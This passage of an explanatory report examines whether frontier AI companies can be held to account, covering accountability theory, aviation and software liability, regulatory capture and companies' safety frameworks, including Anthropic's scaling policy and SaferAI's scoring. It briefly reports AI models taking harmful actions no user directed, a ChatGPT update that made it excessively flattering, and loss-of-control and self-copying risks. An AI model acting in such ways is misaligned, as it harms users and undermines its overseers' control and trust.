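# Judging whether frontier AI companies can be held to account for safety and quality

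## What it means to hold an AI company to a standard

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are computer programs that have learned from vast amounts of text, images and code to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Individuals subscribe to a chatbot, and businesses pay to run the model inside their own products. The main frontier companies are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on how governments might regulate such companies, says that no more than a handful of developers are at the frontier at any moment. Some have grown very fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, took in $33.24 billion in the first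 nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025.

Critics say that these companies avoid responsibility for faulty or dangerous products and resist rules on safety and quality, much as they say other large technology firms have done. The companies and their defenders answer that a firm's own rules can keep up with a fast-moving technology while fixed law cannot, and that the companies have often held products back to their own disadvantage. Nearly everyone in this dispute favours accountability, so the word needs a fixed meaning before it can help decide who is right.

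### Accountability as a relationship

Most writers on AI start from a definition of accountability that comes from the study of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) asked whether the EU had the "accountability deficits" its critics complained of, and found that people used "accountability" to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He proposed a narrower definition, in which a person or organisation (the actor) must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

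Under this definition, an AI company must explain itself to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office; a statement to the world at large does not count. The obligation can be informal, and Bovens even allows an actor to impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A company's voluntary promise can therefore meet the definition, but not if the company remains free to give whatever account it likes or if nobody can do anything about a bad one. The forum does not need the power to punish. An ombudsman often lacks that power, yet can expose a failure that parliament then acts on. A testing body without legal powers could play the same part for AI, provided that a body with such powers pays attention to its findings.

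Bovens wrote about public bodies, and his ideas apply only imperfectly to private firms. Officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, but no such chain connects a company to the public. A company answers to legislators mainly through the laws they pass and the hearings they call. Courts and regulators can hold it to account more directly.

Customers are another possible forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) examines Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without needing permission and are held to account afterwards. On the paper's reading, customers judge the product and punish a poor one by refusing to do business with its developer. A bank can use this sanction effectively if its engineers can test a model before it signs a contract. The sanction doesn't help a hospital whose attackers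 used the model to break in, since the hospital may never have been a customer. Some customers also misuse the models themselves. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mint thought these customers likely included rival AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

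O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) think the definition is too narrow. They object to the image of a forum and want to include the looser account-giving of everyday exchange. They may well be right about how people come to feel answerable to one another, but the narrow definition is more practical for an outsider judging a company, who can find out whether a forum exists and what it can do.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus shows the difference between transparency and accountability. Mint reported that the first risk it listed for investors was that the company's models had behaved in unintended ways and might do so again, including by taking harmful actions that no user had directed. This is a frank disclosure, but the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or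 adequacy. Investors can decline to buy shares, and can sue if the company misled them about what they were buying, but none of this gives anyone the power to make Anthropic change a model. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite of accountability and no more than that, since its role is to give a forum the information it needs.

Good intentions are different from being held to a standard. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to have confidence that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message carried by Hindustan Times (*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of a person or organisation,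 from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement by which others can call them to account. A conscientious company can operate without any such mechanism, and a good mechanism can make even a cynical company behave tolerably. Amodei may be sincere, but his promise concerns the virtue, because the company decides when it has enough confidence and an outsider who disagreed would have nowhere to appeal.

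### Safety, quality and three kinds of standard

Safety means avoiding harm, and quality means that a product reliably does what its maker says it does. If an airliner burns more fuel than its manufacturer promised, the airline will pursue this quality problem under its contract, but no authority will ground the aircraft. A model that writes flawless software for a criminal is high quality but unsafe. Often one fault affects both. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is unreliable and may also kill someone. The difference matters because buyers notice poor quality and can buy elsewhere, whereas an unsafe product may harm strangers. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) makes the point in economic terms, stating that private firms, left alone, tend to produce too little of what benefits society and too much of what damages it.

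Standards also differ in what they control. A *process standard* governs how a firm works. American drug manufacturers must follow written production procedures and keep a record of every batch, and an inspector can find a breach even if every tablet is sound. A *performance standard* sets a result and lets the firm choose how to meet it. US rules require the maker of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that everyone aboard a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds, in darkness and using no more than half the exits. A *disclosure standard* requires a firm to publish information. In the United States, the sponsors of many drug trials must post the results on a public register, even when the drug performs badly.

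Coglianese and Lazer classify rules a little differently. They split process rules into those that prescribe particular equipment or steps and those that require a firm to make its own plan, which they call management-based regulation. They treat disclosure as either a goal in itself or a first step towards making managers plan, rather than as a separate strategy. Treating disclosure separately is still useful when judging companies, because a firm can fully comply with a disclosure rule while its product stays as dangerous as before.

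Management-based regulation comes closest to what AI companies say they already do. The US Department of Agriculture adopted it for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must work out what could contaminate the food at every stage, pick the points at which it can control the hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, state what it will do when one fails, and keep records throughout. The plant chooses the limits and does not need approval for its plan before starting work. But government inspectors can read the plan and all the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this works relatively well where firms differ a great deal and regulators struggle to measure results, because it leaves decisions with the people who know most about the risk. The drawback is ambiguity over what counts as good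 management. An AI company's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, looks a good deal like one of these plans, so the important question is whether an inspector also checks it.

### Five questions, and an airliner

The definition turns into five questions that a reader can put to any promise, policy or law:

1. Is the rule specific enough that a company could break it?
2. Does someone independent check?
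3. Does the public see the result?
4. Can anyone impose a consequence?
5. Has anyone done so?

Bovens's definition leaves the standard largely implicit. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, adds standards to his scheme because a forum needs something to judge conduct against. A promise to "take safety seriously" doesn't provide that. A broad legal duty to "take reasonable care" is also vague, but a court can decide afterwards what it required. Coglianese, in a presentation on regulatory design, counts general duties and liability as a form of regulation in their own right. Vagueness is most harmful when the company that wrote the rule is also the only one that interprets it.

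The last question sets a stricter test than Bovens, who requires only that a sanction be possible. His reason is that an effective penalty may never be used, because it deters everyone from breaking the rule. An unused power is therefore evidence against a regime only when someone has clearly broken the rule and faced no consequences.

Airliner certification shows how these questions apply in practice. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type for airline service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The rules do well on the first question because they set definite limits. When Airbus tested its A380 in 2006, 873 people left the aircraft in 78 seconds, within the 90-second limit. Other requirements are just as definite on paper but harder to test. FAA guidance puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic system failure at about one in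 a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a billion test hours, so the manufacturer has to show by analysis that the design meets this requirement, and much depends on who reviews that analysis.

The FAA has its own engineers and test pilots, but it delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA publishes its safety orders and a summary of each certified design, and investigators publish accident reports, but most of the underlying test data stays confidential.

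The answer to the fourth and fifth questions is clearly yes. The FAA can refuse a certificate, fine a manufacturer or ground a fleet. It grounded the MAX in March 2019, two days after China's regulator did, and kept it out of service in the United States for about twenty months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge. A regime that scores well can still let a dangerous aircraft through, but it can then ground that aircraft over the maker's objections, which a regime of promises could not do.

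Aviation's rules rest on many decades of accidents, and an airliner design may fly for thirty years, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. These differences are a good reason to expect less detailed rules for AI, but a much weaker reason to forgo independent checks. Ordinary regulation can also cover software that learns from data. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied Bovens's conditions to six arrangements for governing AI or proposed as models for it. He rated accountability "strong" under the US regime for medical devices that use AI, of which regulators had authorised more than 1,250, and "failing" for the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, made in early 2026 with a framework he devised himself. Most of the medical devices are also narrow systems that reviewers can still assess,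 and Rost concedes that he cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from weak institutions and how much from more capable AI.

### Resistance and good-faith objection

A company may oppose a rule because it wants to escape any effective rule on the subject (resistance) or because it believes this particular rule is bad (good-faith objection). The two can be hard to tell apart in a press release, and critics of the industry are sometimes too quick to assume they are always the same.

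Opposing a fixed rule is not evidence of bad faith, because some standards are bad. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that regulators may have no way to measure the performance a standard requires, and that a standard offers no real freedom of method if there is only one feasible way to comply. *Types of Regulation* (2016), also in The Regulatory Review, observes that a uniform target can cost some firms far more than it is worth. People with no AI product to sell make similar complaints about AI rules. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the law professor Coglianese and the computer science doctoral student Crum, argues that fixed barriers like roadside guardrails are unrealistic for AI. The Society for Risk Analysis's summary of the paper, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives the reason as the variety of the technology.

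But Coglianese and Crum also propose an alternative, a "leash", by which they mean management-based regulation like that for meat plants, with someone outside the company overseeing it. This suggests that the most useful way to test an objection is to ask what the objector proposes instead and how that proposal fares on the five questions. A company that calls a bill too rigid advances the argument if it proposes a looser rule with an independent inspector. If it offers only its own policy, which it would interpret itself, it is asking to be excused from outside oversight.

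A company's behaviour over time also helps show whether its objections to a bill are sincere. A company that sincerely objects to a crude technical threshold should soften its opposition once legislators replace it. If a company instead raises a new objection each time somebody fixes the last one, the threshold was probably never its main concern. It also helps to compare what a company tells the public with what its lobbyists ask for, and to check whether it already does voluntarily what it calls unworkable. A company that does so may still reasonably fear that a statute will freeze a practice it expects to improve on. But that fear is about where to put the detail, and *From Principles to Rules* treats that as an open choice between legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. The company can support a general duty in the statute and leave the specifics to a regulator who can update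 them.

A company can resist a standard without objecting to it. The Regulatory Review uses Volkswagen as an example of how firms can game a performance standard. Volkswagen rigged its cars' emissions systems so that vehicles that broke the federal limits would pass the tests. Someone had to test the cars on the road to uncover this, because the company's public positions would not have revealed it.

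A company's motives are usually mixed, and an argument that suits its interests may still be correct. A large company may also support a rule out of self-interest if it can bear the cost more easily than its smaller rivals. It is safer to ask what would bind the company if it got its way than to ask whether it is sincere.

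## Why technology firms are said to escape responsibility for their products

Critics made this charge against software makers and social media platforms long before anyone sold access to a chatbot. Much of its force against AI companies comes from the thought that the same thing is happening again. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. (Law) A technology firm seldom has to pay when its product fails or helps someone do harm.
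2. (Economics) Buyers cannot see how safe a product is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so competition does not make up for what the law leaves out.
3. (Politics) Firms use their money and expertise to keep the rules from changing.
4. (Likeness) Frontier AI companies are in the same position and face the same pressures.

If the economic, political and legal premises are all true, AI companies will release products that are less safe than the public would choose, and will continue until someone outside the companies stops them. The economic premise has the best support. Critics tend to overstate the political premise, and the legal premise is true of only some harms.

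### What the law lets software makers avoid

A customer who pays for software usually gets a licence to use it on the maker's terms. US sellers of ordinary goods promise by default that the goods are fit for their usual purpose. State commercial codes let sellers disclaim that promise in conspicuous wording, and software makers almost always do so in their licences, typically by offering the program "as is". Most licences also cap what the maker will pay if something goes wrong, often at the price of the software.

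The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a fix to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence's limit on damages anyway, so Mortenson could recover no more than it had paid for the program.

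A buyer who loses under the contract might turn to tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and does not depend on a contract. But under the economic loss rule, courts seldom let a buyer use a negligence or product liability claim to recover purely financial loss, on the ground that buyer and seller could have divided that risk in their contract. Judges did not invent the rule for software, and a leading US Supreme Court case from 1986 concerned defective turbines in oil tankers. But the rule suits software makers particularly well, because software faults are much more likely to cause financial loss than physical injury.

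Neither protection helps a firm much when its product injures someone. Under the commercial codes, a term limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair, and the economic loss rule does not apply to bodily injuries. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Toyota crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the car's throttle software. Courts have disagreed about whether standalone software is legally a "product", and lawsuits over injuries linked to chatbots have made the question urgent.

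Even for financial loss, the protection has limits. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to go ahead. But a dental practice that lost a day's appointments could not afford such a lawsuit.

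Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate protection that covers content, not defects. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. This left a site that removed some bad posts worse off than one that removed none. Congress responded by barring anyone from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. A person defamed on Facebook can sue the author of the post but not Facebook. Courts read the law broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online kept its immunity even though a man had told it about false posts that were bringing him death threats.

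Section 230 probably does not protect AI companies from claims over their chatbots' answers, although some critics say it does. The law covers information that someone else supplied, and a chatbot's answer is hard to describe that way because it comes from the company's own model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have both said that it should not cover generative AI, although their opinion does not bind a court. Section 230 also does not always protect a platform's own design choices. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour.

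### Why a careful firm may lose to a careless one

Weak liability would matter less if customers rewarded safe products. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives the classic explanation of why they often don't. Anderson began with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks suffered much less, although they spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, but their cash machines did much the same job, and the obvious difference was who paid for a mistake.

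Anderson then borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who faces even odds will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. Anderson argued that security products work the same way, because a maker who spends more on a quality that buyers cannot see has no way to charge for it.

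Buyers of AI models are better off than these car buyers in one respect, because they can try the product before committing to it. But they will mostly test whether it does their own work well, and they have little reason to check whether it would help an attacker harm somebody else. Anderson gives the example of a computer owner who will spend $100 on virus protection but not $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon.

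Anderson also explained why firms release products early. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, costs a great deal to write but almost nothing to copy, and is hard to replace. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product first matters more than releasing a sound one. He quoted the resulting philosophy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and insisted that this was rational behaviour, though others saw it as a moral failing in Bill Gates.

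Anderson's explanation of the pressure to release products early applies less neatly to AI than critics assume. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because other people use it, and the company must pay for the computing power behind every answer. AI companies do face pressure to release early, but it probably comes more from the need for revenue to pay for the next model.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later built a campaign on a similar diagnosis. Jen Easterly, then its director, argued in 2024 that the country had a software quality problem, not a cybersecurity problem. Attackers mostly exploit kinds of defect that makers have known how to avoid for years, but the usual talk of hackers and missed updates blames criminals and customers. Treating insecurity as poor quality is a clever way to get buyers to demand better, but it works only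 where the buyers are the ones who get hurt. CISA's main tool, a pledge launched with 68 companies in May 2024, was also weak because it was voluntary.

Expert evaluation is the usual remedy when buyers cannot see a product's quality, and Anderson described how it can also fail. Under an early US scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Its European counterpart, and then the international Common Criteria, had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory instead. Vendors looked for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed cases and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. An AI company that chooses and pays its own testers faces the same temptation to pick lenient ones.

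Defenders of the industry reasonably reply that a maker can repair software after selling it. A car maker with a bad brake has to recall the cars, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user overnight. It makes sense to tolerate more faults at launch when they are so easy to fix. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days.

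The reply has limits, however. A repair protects future users but doesn't undo harm already done. Updates can also cause harm, as one did in the CrowdStrike crash. Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work, as they have with Meta's Llama models.

Somebody also has to find the fault first. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson put the defender's chance of having found that bug at 10%, but it is closer to 1% on his own assumptions, which strengthens his point.

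### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Legislators could change the incentives by changing the law, but critics say that firms work to prevent this. The best-known version of the claim compares technology with tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) begins with an advertisement that cigarette makers placed in more than 400 American newspapers in 1954. The makers promised to put people's health above every other consideration, and they set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it reported more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Documents later released in litigation showed that the companies had privately accepted the findings on lung cancer while paying to cast doubt on them.

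Abdalla and Abdalla examined who had funded computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among faculty whose funding they could trace, 52% had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had also published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such money. They could not trace the funding of another 16. Including doctoral funding, internships and past jobs raised the count from 19 to 32 of the 33.

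The paper's counts suggest that companies were funding AI research in general, rather than favoring people who wrote about ethics. Of all the AI researchers whose funding could be traced, 48 of 83 (58%) had received direct funding, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. The money may still have influenced what they wrote. A researcher who needs a grant will tend to propose work that the funder likes, and Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this happens whether or not anyone intends it. They say they cannot show intent, because no lawsuit has produced the kind of internal documents that exposed the tobacco firms.

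That makes it a much milder charge than the word "tobacco" suggests. The cigarette makers became notorious because they knew their product killed people and publicly denied it. To say the same of a technology firm, a critic has to show what it knew and what it hid, case by case. This is sometimes possible. Abdalla and Abdalla cite evidence that in each case concerns one company and one subject: leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and internal emails suggesting that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was breaking its data rules before the scandal became public.

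On whether AI is dangerous in general, frontier companies have done almost the opposite of what tobacco companies did. Anthropic listed its own models' misbehaviour first among the risks it described to investors, and no cigarette maker did anything like that in 1954. The comparison may still hold for narrower facts, such as what a company trained a model on or what a particular safety test found. These are harder for outsiders to discover, and a company can withhold them while being candid about the general danger.

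### When influence becomes capture

Critics also accuse the industry of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to govern. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, established firms want more regulation, because licences and similar requirements keep competitors out. Later writers added the opposite case, in which firms obtain weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that covers both cases. A policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence, which excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that officials devised on their own.

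Wei and colleagues discussed this idea with AI policy experts in 17 interviews, none with people who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies steer policymakers towards some questions and away from others. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical detail to arguing with generals over military statistics, which the generals produce themselves. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed using rules to hold back competitors. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it has while regulation is still being debated.

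Those interviews took place in January and February 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group strongly critical of the industry, describes what followed as a collapse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill would harm the state's "innovation economy", and the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Trump administration set out to revoke federal AI policies that it regarded as barriers to innovation. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive the following month.

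The sequence is accurate, but AI Now's reading of it is sometimes too harsh. It accuses Anthropic of "waffling" on SB 1047 because the company first opposed the bill and then said that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. But legislators had amended the bill in between, partly as Anthropic had asked, and a sincere objector would also have softened. Europe also kept a separate directive that makes software producers liable for defective products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

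A larger attempt to document capture shows how hard the idea is to apply without a test of outcomes. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the industry's methods into 27 types and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. But the methods include lobbying, "playing victim" and governments' adoption of the industry's framing, so the count could easily include an official whom the industry persuaded with a good argument. The annotators also found the categories hard to apply. Two of them, working separately, chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture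 occurs.

Public comments on proposed federal rules give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 such comments on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer companies little opportunity for this kind of capture. Companies may have more influence in private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

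Opponents of new rules also use the theory of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may invite capture, since they will have to ask the dominant companies how the technology works. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the livelihoods of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other established groups, so they too would have a reason to pressure a central regulator. Both warnings are fair, and they are reasons to give a regulator its own experts and to publish its meetings. But they do not show that having no regulator is safer, because an unregulated company already has the freedom it would otherwise seek by capturing a regulator.

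The claim that regulation stifles innovation can be partly true even when it is self-serving. Section 230 deserves some credit for the growth of sites that host users' reviews, videos and encyclopaedia entries, which could hardly have grown as they did if they had been liable for every libel. Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, which few people would say of tobacco companies. But the benefits of protecting websites from liability for their users' words are weak evidence on whether a company should be liable for defects in its own product. Makers of cars and medicines are liable for such defects, even though their products have also brought enormous benefits.

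### Treating the labs as ordinary corporations

People who worry about AI safety have often trusted frontier AI companies more than they would trust an oil company. They call the companies "labs", take jobs on their policy teams and read their proposals as impartial advice. Some in the same circles argue that this is a mistake, even if everyone at the companies means well. A company that wants to influence how AI develops has to stay at the frontier, because the best researchers want to work there. Only investors and the giant technology firms can provide the money this takes, and they will not put billions into a company that might withhold its best product for unselfish reasons when a less scrupulous rival would take the money. So a company that starts with other motives must behave like a profit-seeking one or fall behind.

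Supporters of this argument point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit, dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The episode shows that a board's formal power may have little effect, but it is weaker evidence about the power of investors, because the employees had as much leverage as Microsoft and their own reasons to use it, including shares they were about to sell.

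The argument also overstates the financial pressure on such companies. They must earn enough to keep their backers, which is a looser constraint than having to *maximise* profit and varies with their finances. A company with Anthropic's revenue depends less on any single investor than it did when it had little to sell, although it still depends on suppliers of computing power. Safety is also often profitable, because businesses want models that follow instructions and do not leak their data. Profit and safety conflict when a delay would be expensive for the company and the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers. The company then has to weigh its good intentions against its need for money.

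Boeing and the large drug companies are ordinary corporations too. Many of their staff care deeply about safety, and regulators listen to them because they know things nobody else does. But no regulator would accept Boeing's account of its intentions in place of an inspection. Officials likewise have good reason to read an AI company's policy proposal as the work of well-informed people with a lot of money at stake.

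## Reading a company's safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments that each would publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, though California and the European Union have started to attach legal duties to them. To judge a framework, a reader has to work out what it would stop the company from doing.

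### The parts of a framework

It is easiest to start with the risks the company covers. Frameworks deal with catastrophes, and most companies track two to four kinds: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose falls outside all of these. Companies should also explain why they leave out other risks. Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, excludes nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers research on those risks immature. That may be a poor reason, but critics can at least argue with it. Most companies give no reason, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI.

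A framework should also state a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept. A complete risk tolerance gives both a severity and a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it is unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, so an outsider cannot tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

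Most frameworks are built around "if-then" pairs. If a model shows a certain capability, the company must have a certain protection in place. For example, if a model could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, the company must have filters that reliably block such requests. These pairs work best when someone can measure both the capability and the protection. A company could, for instance, require that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model past its restrictions succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a number of this kind.

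Someone then has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the protection is adequate. At OpenAI, leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

Finally, a framework should state what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time. The strongest commitment is a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing the model until the safeguards are ready. Without one, a company can have none of the listed safeguards in place and still claim to be following its framework, as long as it is working on them.

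### One clause, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a clause on models that can automate AI research. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger arrives very quickly.

A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, AI's own contribution is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, developers normally get three times as much computing power in a year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold is unusually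 specific for a safety framework, but only Anthropic can observe most of what it would have to measure.

Anthropic lists the protections it plans for itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plan includes keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, testing its models for dangerous tendencies, and publishing reports that at least one disinterested outsider reviews. Its industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its model would not make even a state-backed team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic uses the words "strong" and "significantly" here instead of setting a numerical risk tolerance.

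Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic's duty depends on its competitors:

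| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until it matches their level of safety |
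| Anything else | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row covers the case that most worries people, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It also covers cases where Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals to be sure. This row seems the most likely to apply, since leading companies tend to release models of similar ability within months of each other. Even in the first row, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic believed about its lead to show that it had broken its promise.

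The policy may already have had some effect. Anthropic activated part of it ahead of its stock-market flotation, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. The company's resulting obligations depend on which threshold a model has crossed and, if it is the one for automated research, on how Anthropic judges its competitors.

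### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories had not published a framework. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. A statement that the company "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it "will". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the results.

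Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best-scoring text on every criterion would have reached 54%, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful number, because a company can't easily call a promise impossible when a competitor has already made it. But it may overstate what the leading developers could manage, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score came from a company outside the five at the frontier. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. One of these companies, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, wrote its framework with help from SaferAI.

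All 12 companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, and none combined a severity with a probability. Nine scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether the safeguards and procedures work, independently of the people managing the risk.

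The study scores what companies have written, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company that makes detailed promises will score well even if it ignores them, while a careful company that publishes little will score badly. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The study also gives companies credit for describing a process whether or not the process is any good, so a company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

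The ranking also depends on what the rater counts. AI Lab Watch, which also considered companies' research and other publications, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Readers would be unwise to draw conclusions from SaferAI's one-point gap between the two companies. The top score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### Promises that are hard to break

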